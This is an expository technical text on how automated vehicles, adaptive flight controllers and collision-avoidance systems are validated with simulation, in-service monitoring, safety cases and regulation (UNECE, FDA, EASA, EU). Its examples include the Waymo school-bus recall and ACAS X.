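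In this approach one trial is a whole history. If 300 histories of 1,000 hours contain no failure, the developer can state with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of vehicles would fail in their first 1,000 hours. This bound averages about 10⁻⁵ failures per hour and does not cover the second thousand hours. Reaching 10⁻⁷ would take 30,000 such histories, or more than 3,400 years of simulated driving. If all the cars in a fleet share what they learn, their combined experience counts as a single history.

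The argument holds only if the simulated experience resembles the real experience over the vehicle's whole service life, including how people respond to the vehicle as it changes. For example, the vehicle might learn to wait less at junctions because simulated drivers always give way. If real drivers do not, it will have learned a dangerous habit from a fault in the simulator.

Another approach is to ignore how the vehicle learns and test everything that it could become. The developer treats each adaptable parameter as a scenario parameter and covers its whole permitted range. In the cut-in above, suppose that the vehicle may learn how long to wait, w, before it starts to react. With braking at 7.5 m/s², the margin in the detailed model is

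m = 9.4 − 10w metres.

If the waiting time w can reach 1 second, the vehicle fails. If the permitted range ends at 0.8 seconds, the smallest margin is 1.4 metres. The developer could test waiting times at steps of 0.1 seconds. Every permitted value is then within 0.05 seconds of a tested one, so if the margin is above 0.5 metres at every tested value, it is also positive at the values in between.

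The relevant figure is the failure rate at the parameter's worst setting, not the average over settings drawn at random. Suppose that the vehicle fails in one cut-in in 10,000 at one of ten settings and never at the other nine. The average is one in 100,000, but a vehicle that has learned the bad setting fails ten times as often and will keep doing so.

Testing the whole range works for a few parameters whose effects vary smoothly. With 30 parameters, testing only the two extremes of each means more than a billion combinations, and a neural network can have millions of weights. Tests with fixed settings also assume that the parameters barely change during a manoeuvre. A controller can become unstable when it switches quickly between two settings, even if it is stable at each.

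The developer can make the range small enough to test by restricting what may change. The perception network could remain frozen while the vehicle learns only its preferred following distance, within fixed limits. For a large network, limiting the output is more practical than limiting the weights. If learning may alter the commanded deceleration by at most 0.5 m/s², it can lower the 7.5 m/s² in the cut-in to 7.0 m/s², reducing the margin by about 0.3 metres. This argument holds only if the limiter works correctly and every behaviour within the limits is safe. Tight limits also reduce what the vehicle can gain from learning.

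### Adaptive control in flight

Engineers have been flying controllers that adapt in flight since the 1950s, with mixed results. The third X-15, an American rocket plane, had a controller that adjusted its gains, meaning how strongly it moved the control surfaces in response to an error. In November 1967 the aircraft entered a spin at high altitude. As the aircraft came out of the spin, the controller began a self-sustaining oscillation in pitch, which prevented it from reducing its gain as the air grew denser. The aircraft broke up and its pilot, Michael Adams, died. The controller could change only a few numbers, so having few adaptable parameters does not guarantee safety. Tests also have to include extreme states such as recovery from a spin.

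NASA later tested a neural network that adapted in flight on a modified F-15. The researchers simulated a failure by locking one of the horizontal tail surfaces, and pilots flew in formation with and without the adaptation. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported in 2007 that the adaptation generally improved the pitch response but produced a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforce each other. The adaptation would have looked successful in a test that measured only pitch. The result also depended on how the pilot reacted, which is hard to simulate.

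### A monitor and a fallback around the learner

Run-time assurance avoids having to prove that the learner is safe. A simple monitor tracks the vehicle and switches control to a simple fallback before the situation becomes irrecoverable. ASTM International's standard F3269 describes this arrangement for aircraft. The learner can change freely because the safety argument depends on the monitor, the switch and the fallback, which do not change.

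For the cut-in, suppose that the fallback brakes at 6 m/s², that the brakes take 0.4 seconds to build up, and that checking and switching take up to 0.2 seconds. To keep the gap above 2 metres at closing speed v, the monitor has to intervene when the gap falls to about

0.2v + v²/12 + 0.2v + 2 metres.

The monitor would take over when the gap shrinks to the required gap plus the distance lost during switching, brake build-up and full braking. At 10 metres per second, this total is 14.3 metres. The assertive release doesn't brake until the gap has shrunk to 10.5 metres, so the monitor would take over earlier and prevent the failure.

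This argument has its own assumptions:

- The vehicle starts in a state from which the fallback can succeed. If a car cuts in 12 metres ahead at the same closing speed, the gap is already below 14.3 metres and the guarantee does not apply.
- The monitor measures the situation correctly. If it uses the same camera software as the learner, both can miss the same motorcycle. A separate radar would help.
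- The fallback is safe wherever the monitor may trigger it. Braking at 6 m/s² in front of a close lorry may cause the collision that it was supposed to prevent.
- The monitor allows for the worst that the learner can do before the switch. If the learner accelerates at 3 m/s² for those 0.2 seconds, the required gap grows by about 1.2 metres.

The developer still uses simulation, but to test the monitor and the fallback against the most dangerous commands the learner could send, rather than to estimate what the learner usually does. These tests do not depend on a particular learner, so their results remain valid after updates and during online learning, as long as the vehicle stays within the states the tests covered. The developer also has to count unnecessary interventions, because a learner rewarded for speed may come to drive right at the monitor's limit and trigger the fallback many times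 a day.

In 2020 Darren Cofer and colleagues demonstrated an architecture based on F3269 with a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft. They added several different monitors, and the system stayed safe despite defects in the network. Taxiing is a favourable case because an aircraft that is going off course can usually stop. A vehicle on a motorway has no equally simple fallback, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

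### Rules for changes after approval

Regulators either assess each change as it arises or approve a range of changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers the second option for medical devices that use AI. Under its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan with the original application. The plan should describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer does not need a new submission for each modification in it. The guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

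For an insulin pump, such a plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the glucose prediction model every year, provided each new version causes no more episodes of low blood sugar than the old one in a specified set of simulated patients. Fixing the test in advance prevents the manufacturer from adjusting the threshold to suit the results. But it also means the FDA approves the test before anyone has seen the versions it will be used on. If retraining causes an unforeseen fault, such as poor dosing during exercise, the test may miss it.

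Vehicle rules take the other approach. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156*, in force since January 2021, applies to cars, lorries, trailers and agricultural vehicles that permit software updates. It requires manufacturers to operate a management system for those updates. According to *UNECE R156*, a guide by the software company itemis, the manufacturer has to assess whether each update, including any that a workshop installs by cable, affects the existing approval or requires an extension. An identification number, the RXSWIN, shows which software configuration an approval covers.

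No. 156 regulates how manufacturers manage updates, but it doesn't set how much testing each update needs. If an update changes how the vehicle responds to cut-ins, the safety evidence has to satisfy the regulation for automated driving. Some administrative details are also unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in May 2026 a UN working group reviewed proposals on the continued validity of approvals and still had to discuss how the identification number applies to components.

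Online learning does not fit this system well. The regulation defines a software update as a package that upgrades software to a new version. A car that adjusts its own parameters receives no package, and its identification number would stay the same even though its behaviour changed.

Under Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If the system continues to learn in service, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the initial assessment do not count as substantial, which resembles the FDA's approach. Most of the Act does not apply directly to road vehicles and aircraft. Instead, lawmakers must take the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 into account when they write rules for those sectors. Article 43 is in a different section, so its treatment of learning does not automatically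 apply to them.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for aviation in response to that same Section 2. The proposal, NPA 2025-07, covers AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to the individual fields of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its third concept paper on AI, with comments due by 12 August. In its announcement, EASA (2026) lists reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation that doesn't require a person to be present among the additions, but not learning in service.

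EASA's September 2026 conference paper does not mention it either. The paper treats configuration control and performance monitoring as parts of AI assurance, and warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates. Configuration control is straightforward for a frozen or updated system, but an aircraft that changed its own parameters would need a record of every change.

EASA's existing guidance is strict even for frozen systems. In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA says it will initially accept supervised learning only in components below the two highest assurance levels, which are for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It accepts unsupervised learning only at a low level. EASA also rules out reducing the assurance level for items within an AI component. This may remove one reason to use run-time assurance, because designers often surround a complex function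 with independent protection so that they can develop the function itself to a lower level.

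## Checking predictions in service and renewing the models

If a simulation predicts one death in a hundred million hours, nobody can check that rate within the service life of one software release. But the simulation also predicts how often the vehicle will brake hard or come close to another car, and a fleet operator can check those predictions within weeks.

### Predicting first and counting afterwards

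Precursors are frequent, mostly harmless events that tend to precede accidents, such as hard braking, small gaps and fallback manoeuvres. Before release, the developer records how many to expect in each scenario type:

expected count = hours driven × encounters per hour × probability of the precursor per encounter.

Suppose the vehicle meets two cut-ins an hour and the simulation predicts hard braking in one cut-in in a thousand. A hundred cars driving 15 hours a day complete 10,000 hours in a week. The developer should expect 20 such events in those 10,000 hours, but the fleet records 30.

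If the events are independent and λ is the expected number, the Poisson formula gives the probability of exactly k events as

e^(−λ) λᵏ/k!.

With λ = 20, the probability of 30 or more events is about 2%. Either the fleet had an unusual week or the prediction was too low.

This calculation treats the predicted 20 events as exact. If the prediction has a standard error of 4 events, the probability of 30 or more rises to about 7%, which is much weaker evidence against the simulation. The developer therefore has to record the uncertainty along with the prediction, because adding it later would make it easy to explain away any result.

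The comparison has to be separate for each scenario type, because errors can cancel in the total:

| Scenario type | Hard braking expected | Hard braking observed |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 20 | 30 |
| Car ahead brakes hard | 60 | 51 |
| Stationary obstacle in lane | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 85 | 85 |

A count well below the prediction also needs an explanation. If 20 events are expected, the probability of seeing ten or fewer is about 1%. The vehicle may be better than predicted, but the logging software may also be missing events or using a different threshold for hard braking than the simulator does.

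### Checking every week

If a developer checks a correct prediction once with a 5% test, the chance of a false alarm is 5%. If the developer repeats the test as data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19% after ten tests and about 25% after twenty. A developer who never stops testing will eventually get a false alarm.

A sequential test allows for this. Let E be the number of events expected so far and N the number observed. To look for a rate 50% above the prediction, the developer calculates

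L = 1.5ᴺ × e^(−0.5E).

L is the probability of the observed count if the true rate is 1.5 times the prediction, divided by its probability if the prediction is correct. The developer raises an alarm when L reaches 20. If the prediction is correct, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 1 in 20, however often the developer checks. This is because L then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. The gambler has $1 on average at any time, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20.

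With 30 events observed and 20 expected, L is 8.7, so there is no alarm yet; 33 events would trigger one. If the true rate is 1.5 times the prediction from the start, the alarm comes on average after about 30 expected events, or 15,000 hours. A developer who monitors twenty scenario types can keep the overall false-alarm probability at 5% by raising the threshold to 400.

A long good record makes this test slow to detect a later rise in the event rate. After 200 expected and 200 observed events, L is about 6 × 10⁻⁹, so detecting a 50% rise that begins then takes about 200 more expected events, instead of the 30 needed when L is 1. The cumulative sum method avoids this delay by resetting L to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With this method a false alarm will eventually occur, so the 5% guarantee no longer holds, and the developer instead sets the threshold by how many false alarms a year are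 tolerable.

All these tests assume independent events, so ten hard brakings at the same roadworks site should count as one.

### Fewer warnings, more harm

Serious accidents can become more frequent even as their precursors become rarer. The assertive release in the previous section brakes less often, but too late in some cut-ins. Suppose it reduces hard braking from 20 events to 12 in 20,000 cut-ins and raises the collision probability from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per cut-in. The expected number of collisions in those cut-ins rises from 0.0002 to 0.002. The fleet will almost certainly have no collisions, and its record will look better than before because there was less hard braking.

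Other failures leave no precursor in the vehicle's log. A car that fails to detect a motorcycle doesn't brake for it. It doesn't log a small gap either, because it calculates gaps from the same detections. To find such cases, the developer has to process a sample of the raw recordings with different software and follow up complaints and police reports.

A European Commission paper from October 2026 measured how well some precursors identify crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, the American study of everyday driving. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832 in distinguishing crashes from normal driving. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous on that measure than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving, so guessing would score 0.5. Time to collision ranks about one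 pair in six wrongly. The drivers were human, and a measure that identifies their crashes may not identify those of an automated vehicle, which makes different mistakes.

### Locating the cause

After an alarm, the developer should first check how many cut-ins the fleet met. If it met 24,000 instead of 20,000, the expected number of hard brakings was 24, and 30 or more would occur by chance about 13% of the time. The extra cut-ins then explain much of the mismatch, but they also weaken the safety claim, because more frequent cut-ins lower the permitted failure probability for each one.

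If the number of cut-ins matched the prediction, their gaps and speeds may have changed. If they have not, the developer can compare software releases and sensor versions, then check whether other drivers respond to the same manoeuvre differently than they did a few months earlier. Finally, the developer re-simulates the recorded events from their measured starting conditions. If the software and the other car's movements are the same, but the real car had 1 metre to spare and the simulated one has 4, the model is wrong.

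| Cause | Typical evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Changed exposure | More cut-ins or shorter gaps, but the usual outcome in comparable ones | Reweight the existing runs and recalculate the failure rate |
| Changed system | The rate jumps with a release, a sensor or a worn part | Return to the old version or repair the part, then repeat the affected tests |
| Changed behaviour by others | Drivers or pedestrians react differently to the same manoeuvre | Refit the traffic model to new recordings and run the scenarios again |
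| Model wrong from the start | Re-simulation does not reproduce the recorded events | Withdraw every claim that depends on the faulty part until it passes a new validation |

The timing of a mismatch can suggest the wrong cause. If a model overestimates grip on wet roads and the fleet enters service in a dry summer, the mismatch appears only in autumn and looks like a change, even though the model was wrong from the start. Several causes can also act together, for example when an update makes the vehicles leave longer gaps and other drivers begin to move into them.

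When a developer withdraws a claim, the vehicle's behaviour has to change. If the simulated spray is wrong, for example, the developer should remove wet motorways from the operational design domain. The claim for dry roads can stand if it never relied on the spray model. The developer needs new events to validate the repaired model.

### Triggers set before release

After release, the developer has a fleet earning money and can nearly always find a harmless explanation for a bad month. It is therefore better to agree the triggers and the responses with the authority beforehand. A set for the motorway system might look like this, with invented thresholds:

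| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| L reaches 400 in any scenario type | Find the cause within two weeks, or restrict operation in that scenario type |
| Very tight cut-ins occur more than once every 200 hours | Recalculate the failure rate before the fleet grows |
| Vehicles spend more than 0.1% of their time outside the validation domain | Make new track measurements and paired runs there |
| More than 0.3% of events fit no listed scenario type | Add types and repeat the coverage analysis |
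| The vehicle causes one serious collision in a cut-in | Suspend the claim for cut-ins at once |

The last trigger needs no sequential test. If the prediction of 0.0002 collisions is right, the probability of even one is about 1 in 5,000, so waiting for a second to confirm the result would be indefensible.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals and wait until the signals end. In late 2025, Waymo's driverless cars sometimes stopped for such a bus and then drove past it while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature to keep the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do.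 After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus, and the car moved off.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. Waymo's field monitoring detected this event, but the company established its significance only later. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 17 October, after a media report of a single incident, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) and a later account by the accident investigators. Waymo began to install a fix on 5 November, 44 days after the first known event, and had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

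The cause was a change to the system, in which a new prediction method interacted badly with an old feature. The relevant precursor was a breach of a traffic rule. Counting hard braking or small gaps would probably not have revealed the fault, because a car can pass a stopped bus slowly and smoothly.

The recall shows that Waymo's checks before release did not prevent the behaviour, but it does not establish that a simulation failed. Waymo does not mention simulation in its report to NHTSA, and refers to testing only in describing the "successful validation" of the fix. The tests may have contained no suitable school-bus scenario, or moving off early may not have counted as a failure. The simulated buses may never have triggered the faulty prediction, or a test may have revealed the problem and somebody underestimated it.

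Incidents continued after the fix. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up pupils. It asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The findings are preliminary, and the board has not yet determined the probable cause. A simulation that assumes remote assistants always answer correctly would miss this failure. The developer needs to measure how often assistants are wrong and include those errors in the simulation.

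Waymo reported another fault in May 2026. On faster roads, its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Since the cars had detected the water, making only the sensor simulation more realistic would not have exposed this fault.

### What crash rates can confirm

Crash records measure the outcome that matters, but only in broad categories. A peer-reviewed study by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human benchmarks for the same cities and kinds of road. Waymo's vehicles had significantly fewer crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury. For collisions between vehicles at intersections, the rate of crashes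 with a reported injury was 96% lower (confidence interval 87% to 99%), and the rate with an airbag deployment was 91% lower (76% to 98%).

This is good evidence that the cars crashed less often than human drivers in those places, but weak evidence about any simulation, because the study compares Waymo with people rather than with a predicted rate. The interval for Waymo's rate of injuries at intersections runs from 1% to 13% of the human rate, so two simulations whose predictions differed by a factor of ten could both agree with the data. The cars also ran many software releases over those miles. At the American average of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 0.7 deaths in that distance, far too few for a comparison.

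A system can also have a low overall crash rate and a serious fault in one situation. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Even if the company's figure is accurate, it could hardly have revealed the problem, because encounters with stopped school buses are such a small part of all driving.

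### Monitoring under UN Regulation No. 185

The new UN regulation requires continuous monitoring and reporting in service, as well as a data storage system for automated driving, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Annex 3 covers the occurrences that manufacturers must report. The European Commission's proposed explanation of this annex connects monitoring and reporting with analysis, system updates and continuous improvement, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

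The guidance being prepared for the regulation fills in much of the detail. According to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it includes thresholds for "critical occurrences" and separate templates for short-term and periodic reports. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the drafting group has been working on examples of vehicles operating outside their design domain and on ways to turn monitored events into new test scenarios. In the European Union, the 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles already provides for manufacturers to report data from vehicles in use to the approval authorities (EUR-Lex).

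Reports of occurrences test a simulation only when compared with its predictions. If an authority learns of 30 cases of hard braking when another vehicle cut in, it cannot judge that number unless the manufacturer had predicted one, such as 20. Authorities should therefore ask for the expected rates, with their uncertainty, before they grant approval.

The rules on monitoring are likely to change. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in October 2026 objective, measurable criteria for classes of occurrence, a division of responsibilities between operators and manufacturers, and an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such a plan would have to deal with failures like the school-bus fault, which a single release carried to more than 3,000 cars. The topics listed for the second phase of the UN work include precursor measures and remote assistance,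 and drafts are due by January 2029.

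## Assembling the safety case and judging it

An approval authority may receive a million simulated cut-ins, sixty track tests and a monitoring plan and still not know whether the vehicle is safe enough. The safety case has to explain how this evidence supports the claim that it is, in enough detail for an outsider to find any weak step.

### A safety case for the cut-in

Developers often draw a safety case as a tree, for example in Goal Structuring Notation, which Tim Kelly developed at the University of York in the 1990s. The main claim is at the top, with narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Each branch includes an argument that the lower claims are enough to establish the higher one. A defeater is a finding that would overturn a claim. If the developer lists possible defeaters before the tests, it is harder to explain them away afterwards.

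Suppose the main claim is that release 7 of the driving software has at most 10⁻⁸ collisions per cut-in on dry motorways, at closing speeds of up to 10 metres per second. With invented evidence, the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Uncertainty | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A run that passes contains no collision | Criteria for the gaps ahead and behind, fixed before the runs | Collisions with vehicles in other lanes | A passing run in which any vehicle is hit |
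| 2. The simulated cut-ins match real ones | 6,000 recorded cut-ins | Few records of very short gaps | Very tight cut-ins more than once every 200 hours |
| 3. Detailed and real margins differ by at most 1 m | 60 track tests, all within 1 m | Up to 5% of comparable cut-ins could have larger errors | A larger error in any track test |
| 4. Reduced and detailed margins differ by at most 2 m | 999 paired runs and a calculation for the brakes | The calculation does not cover perception | A larger difference in any new paired run |
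| 5. Simulated failures are rare enough | Weighted runs, and random runs as a check | An overlooked type of failure | A failure where the sampler hardly looked |
| 6. The cars in service match the tested system | Software and hardware identifiers | Worn brakes, dirty sensors | A car with an untested part or version |

Claims 3 and 4 together mean that a cut-in with more than 3 metres to spare in the reduced model is also a pass on the road. Claims 2 and 5 allow a failure rate to be estimated from those passes. Claim 1 connects that rate to collisions, and claim 6 to the cars customers drive.

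The evidence falls far short of supporting the main claim, although the table looks complete. The track tests cannot rule out collisions in up to 5% of cut-ins, which is five million times the permitted rate. Physical limits can close much of this gap for brakes and tyres, but not for the camera software.

The developer could add a separate radar that brakes when the camera has missed something. If each sensor misses one merging car in 10,000, and the misses are independent, both miss the same car once in 100 million cut-ins, which is exactly the permitted rate. By the 3/n rule, showing that a sensor is this good takes about 30,000 real cut-ins without a miss. A hundred cars with safety drivers would meet that many in ten days. But if one camera miss in a hundred coincides with a radar miss, perhaps because a motorcycle is riding close beside a lorry, both sensors fail together once in a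 million cut-ins, a hundred times too often. Thirty thousand cut-ins without a miss provide almost no evidence about whether the sensors fail together this often, so their independence is the part of the case that most needs challenging.

### Turning conditions into limits of use

The main claim applies only on dry roads and at closing speeds of up to 10 metres per second. These conditions protect people only if the vehicle can keep to them.

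The vehicle can't control a merging car's speed, so it has to limit the closing speed by controlling its own. If the safety case limits closing speed to 10 metres per second and traffic in the next lane is moving at 15, the vehicle should not pass it at more than 25. The limit therefore has to become a speed rule in the software, and the developer has to test that rule.

Rain is more difficult because it can begin during a journey. Suppose the vehicle needs 20 seconds to recognise a wet road and slow down or hand over to the driver. During that time it is driving outside the conditions the main claim covers, and another car may cut in. The safety case needs a separate claim for this transition, with evidence from wet roads.

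### What an assessor should ask for

The assessor should pick results at random from the safety case and have the manufacturer regenerate them from the stored versions of the simulator and the driving software. If one result in seven was irreproducible, a sample of 20 would include at least one such result about 95% of the time. For the same chance of finding an error that affects one result in a hundred, the assessor would need a sample of about 300.

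A safety case usually presents a selection of the simulation runs, so the assessor also needs the full log, including runs the manufacturer stopped or discarded. Suppose that 40 of 10,000 runs ended because the simulator crashed. If the other 9,960 passed and the manufacturer leaves out the 40, the failure rate appears to be zero. But a simulator may be most likely to crash when two vehicles overlap, as they do in a collision. Until someone explains the 40 runs, the assessor should count them as failures, which makes the rate 0.4%.

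To look for missed failures, the assessor should choose scenarios that passed in the reduced model but were never run in the detailed one, and have them run there. The assessor should pick some at random and others with margins just above the value at which the manufacturer stops checking.

An independent rerun can use the manufacturer's simulator or one built by another team. If the assessor runs the manufacturer's simulator on another computer and gets the same margins, the records are correct, but the simulator may still be wrong. A rerun in another team's simulator can reveal errors in the model, unless both teams made the same wrong assumption.

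Finally, the assessor should choose some track tests the manufacturer hasn't seen. Twenty cut-ins without a collision show only that the failure rate is below about 14%, so they are almost no evidence that the system meets a target of 10⁻⁸. They are much more useful for testing the simulator. Before each run, the manufacturer writes down the margin the simulator predicts. If the manufacturer claims that at least 95% of predictions are correct to within 1 metre, and four of the 20 are not, the claim is probably false, because a result at least this bad would occur only 1.6% of the time if it were true.

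### Audit, review and confirmatory tests under UN Regulation No. 185

Under UN Regulation No. 185, which was still in its objection period in November 2026, assessors examine the manufacturer, the argument and the vehicle.

Assessors audit the manufacturer's safety management system, which covers how the company finds hazards, controls changes and responds to incidents. They then review the safety case, which must show that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The law firm Sidley calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft global regulation and notes that authorities may require demonstrations, audits or more testing to support its claims. An amendment that became part of GTR 26 in June requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each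 simulation toolchain (GlobalAutoRegs). An assessor can then check, for example, whether the manufacturer simulated wet roads with a tool it had described as suitable only for dry ones.

Confirmatory tests supplement this review. Under a European Commission proposal for the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the assessor may choose scenarios based on the system description and the claims in the safety case. The tests can take place inside the operating domain, at its boundary or outside it, and may be virtual if they stay within what the simulator can represent. A test on the manufacturer's own simulator can expose a false record or a poor choice of scenarios, but it repeats any error in the model.

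SAE International, a standards organisation for vehicle engineers, proposed letting assessors point out scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and ask for more (GlobalAutoRegs). It also proposed describing confirmatory testing as a check that the manufacturer's own testing was accurate, except for road tests that cannot be repeated exactly (GlobalAutoRegs). A handful of tests can realistically serve this purpose.

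Under draft UNECE guidance, a manufacturer would repeat any confirmatory test that seems to show a breach. If the manufacturer gets the same result, it develops a remedy. If not, the manufacturer and the assessor discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next. This protects manufacturers from faulty test equipment, but a system that behaves differently from run to run could pass the repeat test by chance. If a vehicle fails one time in ten, it will usually pass when the manufacturer repeats the test, and the failure the assessor found will look like a mistake. Both sides should therefore repeat the test many times.

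Authorities will also have to agree on what counts as a convincing case. A workshop on implementing the two UN texts, chaired by Canada, France and Japan, first met on 15 October 2026 to exchange experience and interpretations (GlobalAutoRegs). The United Kingdom has raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the car, so that a supplier could sell it to several manufacturers without repeating the whole assessment. Its paper warns that information could be withheld and legal responsibility could become unclear. In the cut-in example, the supplier might know only the camera's error rate and the car maker only the brakes' response time, so neither could check the combined margin.

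### How the EU assesses fully automated vehicles

The European Commission's 2022 regulation combines a similar audit and review with a list of physical tests. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its safety management system, which is valid for at most three years and can be withdrawn by the authority. It must also show that the vehicle adds no risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Very safe driving on empty roads therefore can't offset poor performance when other vehicles cut in.

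The authority verifies the argument through spot checks and tests. The manufacturer may keep confidential analyses on its own premises instead of submitting them, provided the authority can inspect them there. Manufacturers must keep this material for ten years after production of the vehicle type ends.

The authority, not the manufacturer, chooses the combinations of test parameters. The cut-in tests must include merging vehicles that hold their speed, accelerate or brake. They must also include motorcycles and bicycles as well as cars, where suitable targets exist. Another test checks that the vehicle does not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it could safely drive over, such as a small branch. This catches some of the needless braking that would help the vehicle pass a collision test.

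Approval may not rest on simulation alone, and simulation may not replace the listed physical tests. The fourth level in the Commission's guide to simulation credibility, where simulation replaces certification tests, therefore can't apply to those physical tests. Simulation adds evidence about conditions that are hard to create on a track. Under the regulation, an approved system's remaining risk counts as acceptable for entry into service, but the manufacturer stays responsible for the system's safety throughout its life.

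Until 2026, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type per year in the EU. In March 2026 the European Commission adopted an amendment that makes it possible to register unlimited numbers for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself through a car park to a space. The Commission called this the first step in lifting the cap, so the cap still applies to other uses.

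Parking is a sensible place to begin. The vehicle may not exceed 30 km/h, and with a delay of half a second and braking of 6 m/s² it can stop from that speed within 10 metres. The requirement is also stricter than on the road, because the vehicle must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its path, without the allowance made elsewhere for unavoidable cut-ins. If a child could step out from behind a parked car 2 metres ahead, the same vehicle could go no faster than about 10 km/h to stop in time. The authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand scenarios beyond those listed.

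### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA writes standards and can investigate defects and order recalls, but it doesn't approve a car before sale. A developer of automated vehicles may produce a safety case, but no federal authority has to accept it first.

The United States nevertheless voted for GTR 26 in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs). Before the vote, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked whether the draft was technically feasible, whether it conflicted with American standards and how it would affect innovation. On 31 July, NHTSA also began consulting on updates to its guidance for automated driving. It plans to publish drafts chapter by chapter and then combine them, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Possible chapters cover safety cases, safety management, and verification and validation with advanced testing methods. The comment period runs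 until 31 July 2027 and may be extended, so the final guidance is unlikely to appear before then. Because the guidance will be voluntary, a developer could ignore any chapter on safety cases without breaking a rule.

### ACAS X: simulated encounters in the air

Airliners carry a system called TCAS II that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. ACAS X is a family of successors that MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS II by hand. For ACAS X, a computer works out in advance which advice has the lowest expected penalty in each situation, with penalties for collisions and unnecessary alerts, and stores the results in a table. RTCA and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies for avionics standards, published the standard for ACAS Xa, the airliner version, in 2018. Standards for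 the large-drone and small-drone versions followed in 2020 and 2022, respectively.

Mid-air collisions are too rare to show which system is better, so the developers relied on encounter models. An encounter model is a probability distribution over the ways two aircraft approach each other, including their altitudes, speeds, turns and climb rates. Lincoln Laboratory fitted its models to many months of recordings from more than a hundred American radars. It built separate models for aircraft under air traffic control and for those flying without it. European researchers evaluated ACAS Xa on a model of European traffic.

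The developers ran candidate tables through millions of simulated encounters, each with and without the system, and counted near mid-air collisions. These are encounters in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The main measure is the

risk ratio = near collisions with the system / near collisions without it.

Suppose a set of encounters contains 10,000 near collisions without the system. With it, 1,500 of them still occur, and its advice causes 300 new ones. The risk ratio is 1,800/10,000 = 0.18, of which the system itself added 0.03. The International Civil Aviation Organization's ceiling for this ratio is 0.18 when the other aircraft has no such system, 0.04 when both aircraft have one and both pilots respond, and 0.32 when the other aircraft has one but its pilot does not respond. Lincoln Laboratory reported that ACAS X had a lower simulated collision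 risk than TCAS II and gave fewer alerts.

These ratios depend heavily on how the simulated pilots behave. The standard pilot begins to respond after five seconds, with a fixed acceleration. Real pilots may respond late, or not at all. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew followed the controller's instruction to descend instead of the TCAS instruction to climb. The evaluations of ACAS X therefore also included simulated pilots who respond slowly or not at all.

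Flight tests checked whether the real sensors, computers and displays worked as the simulation assumed. The FAA flew a prototype of ACAS Xa in staged encounters in 2013, and NASA flew the drone version on a remotely piloted aircraft in 2014. A few hundred encounters were too few to measure a risk ratio.

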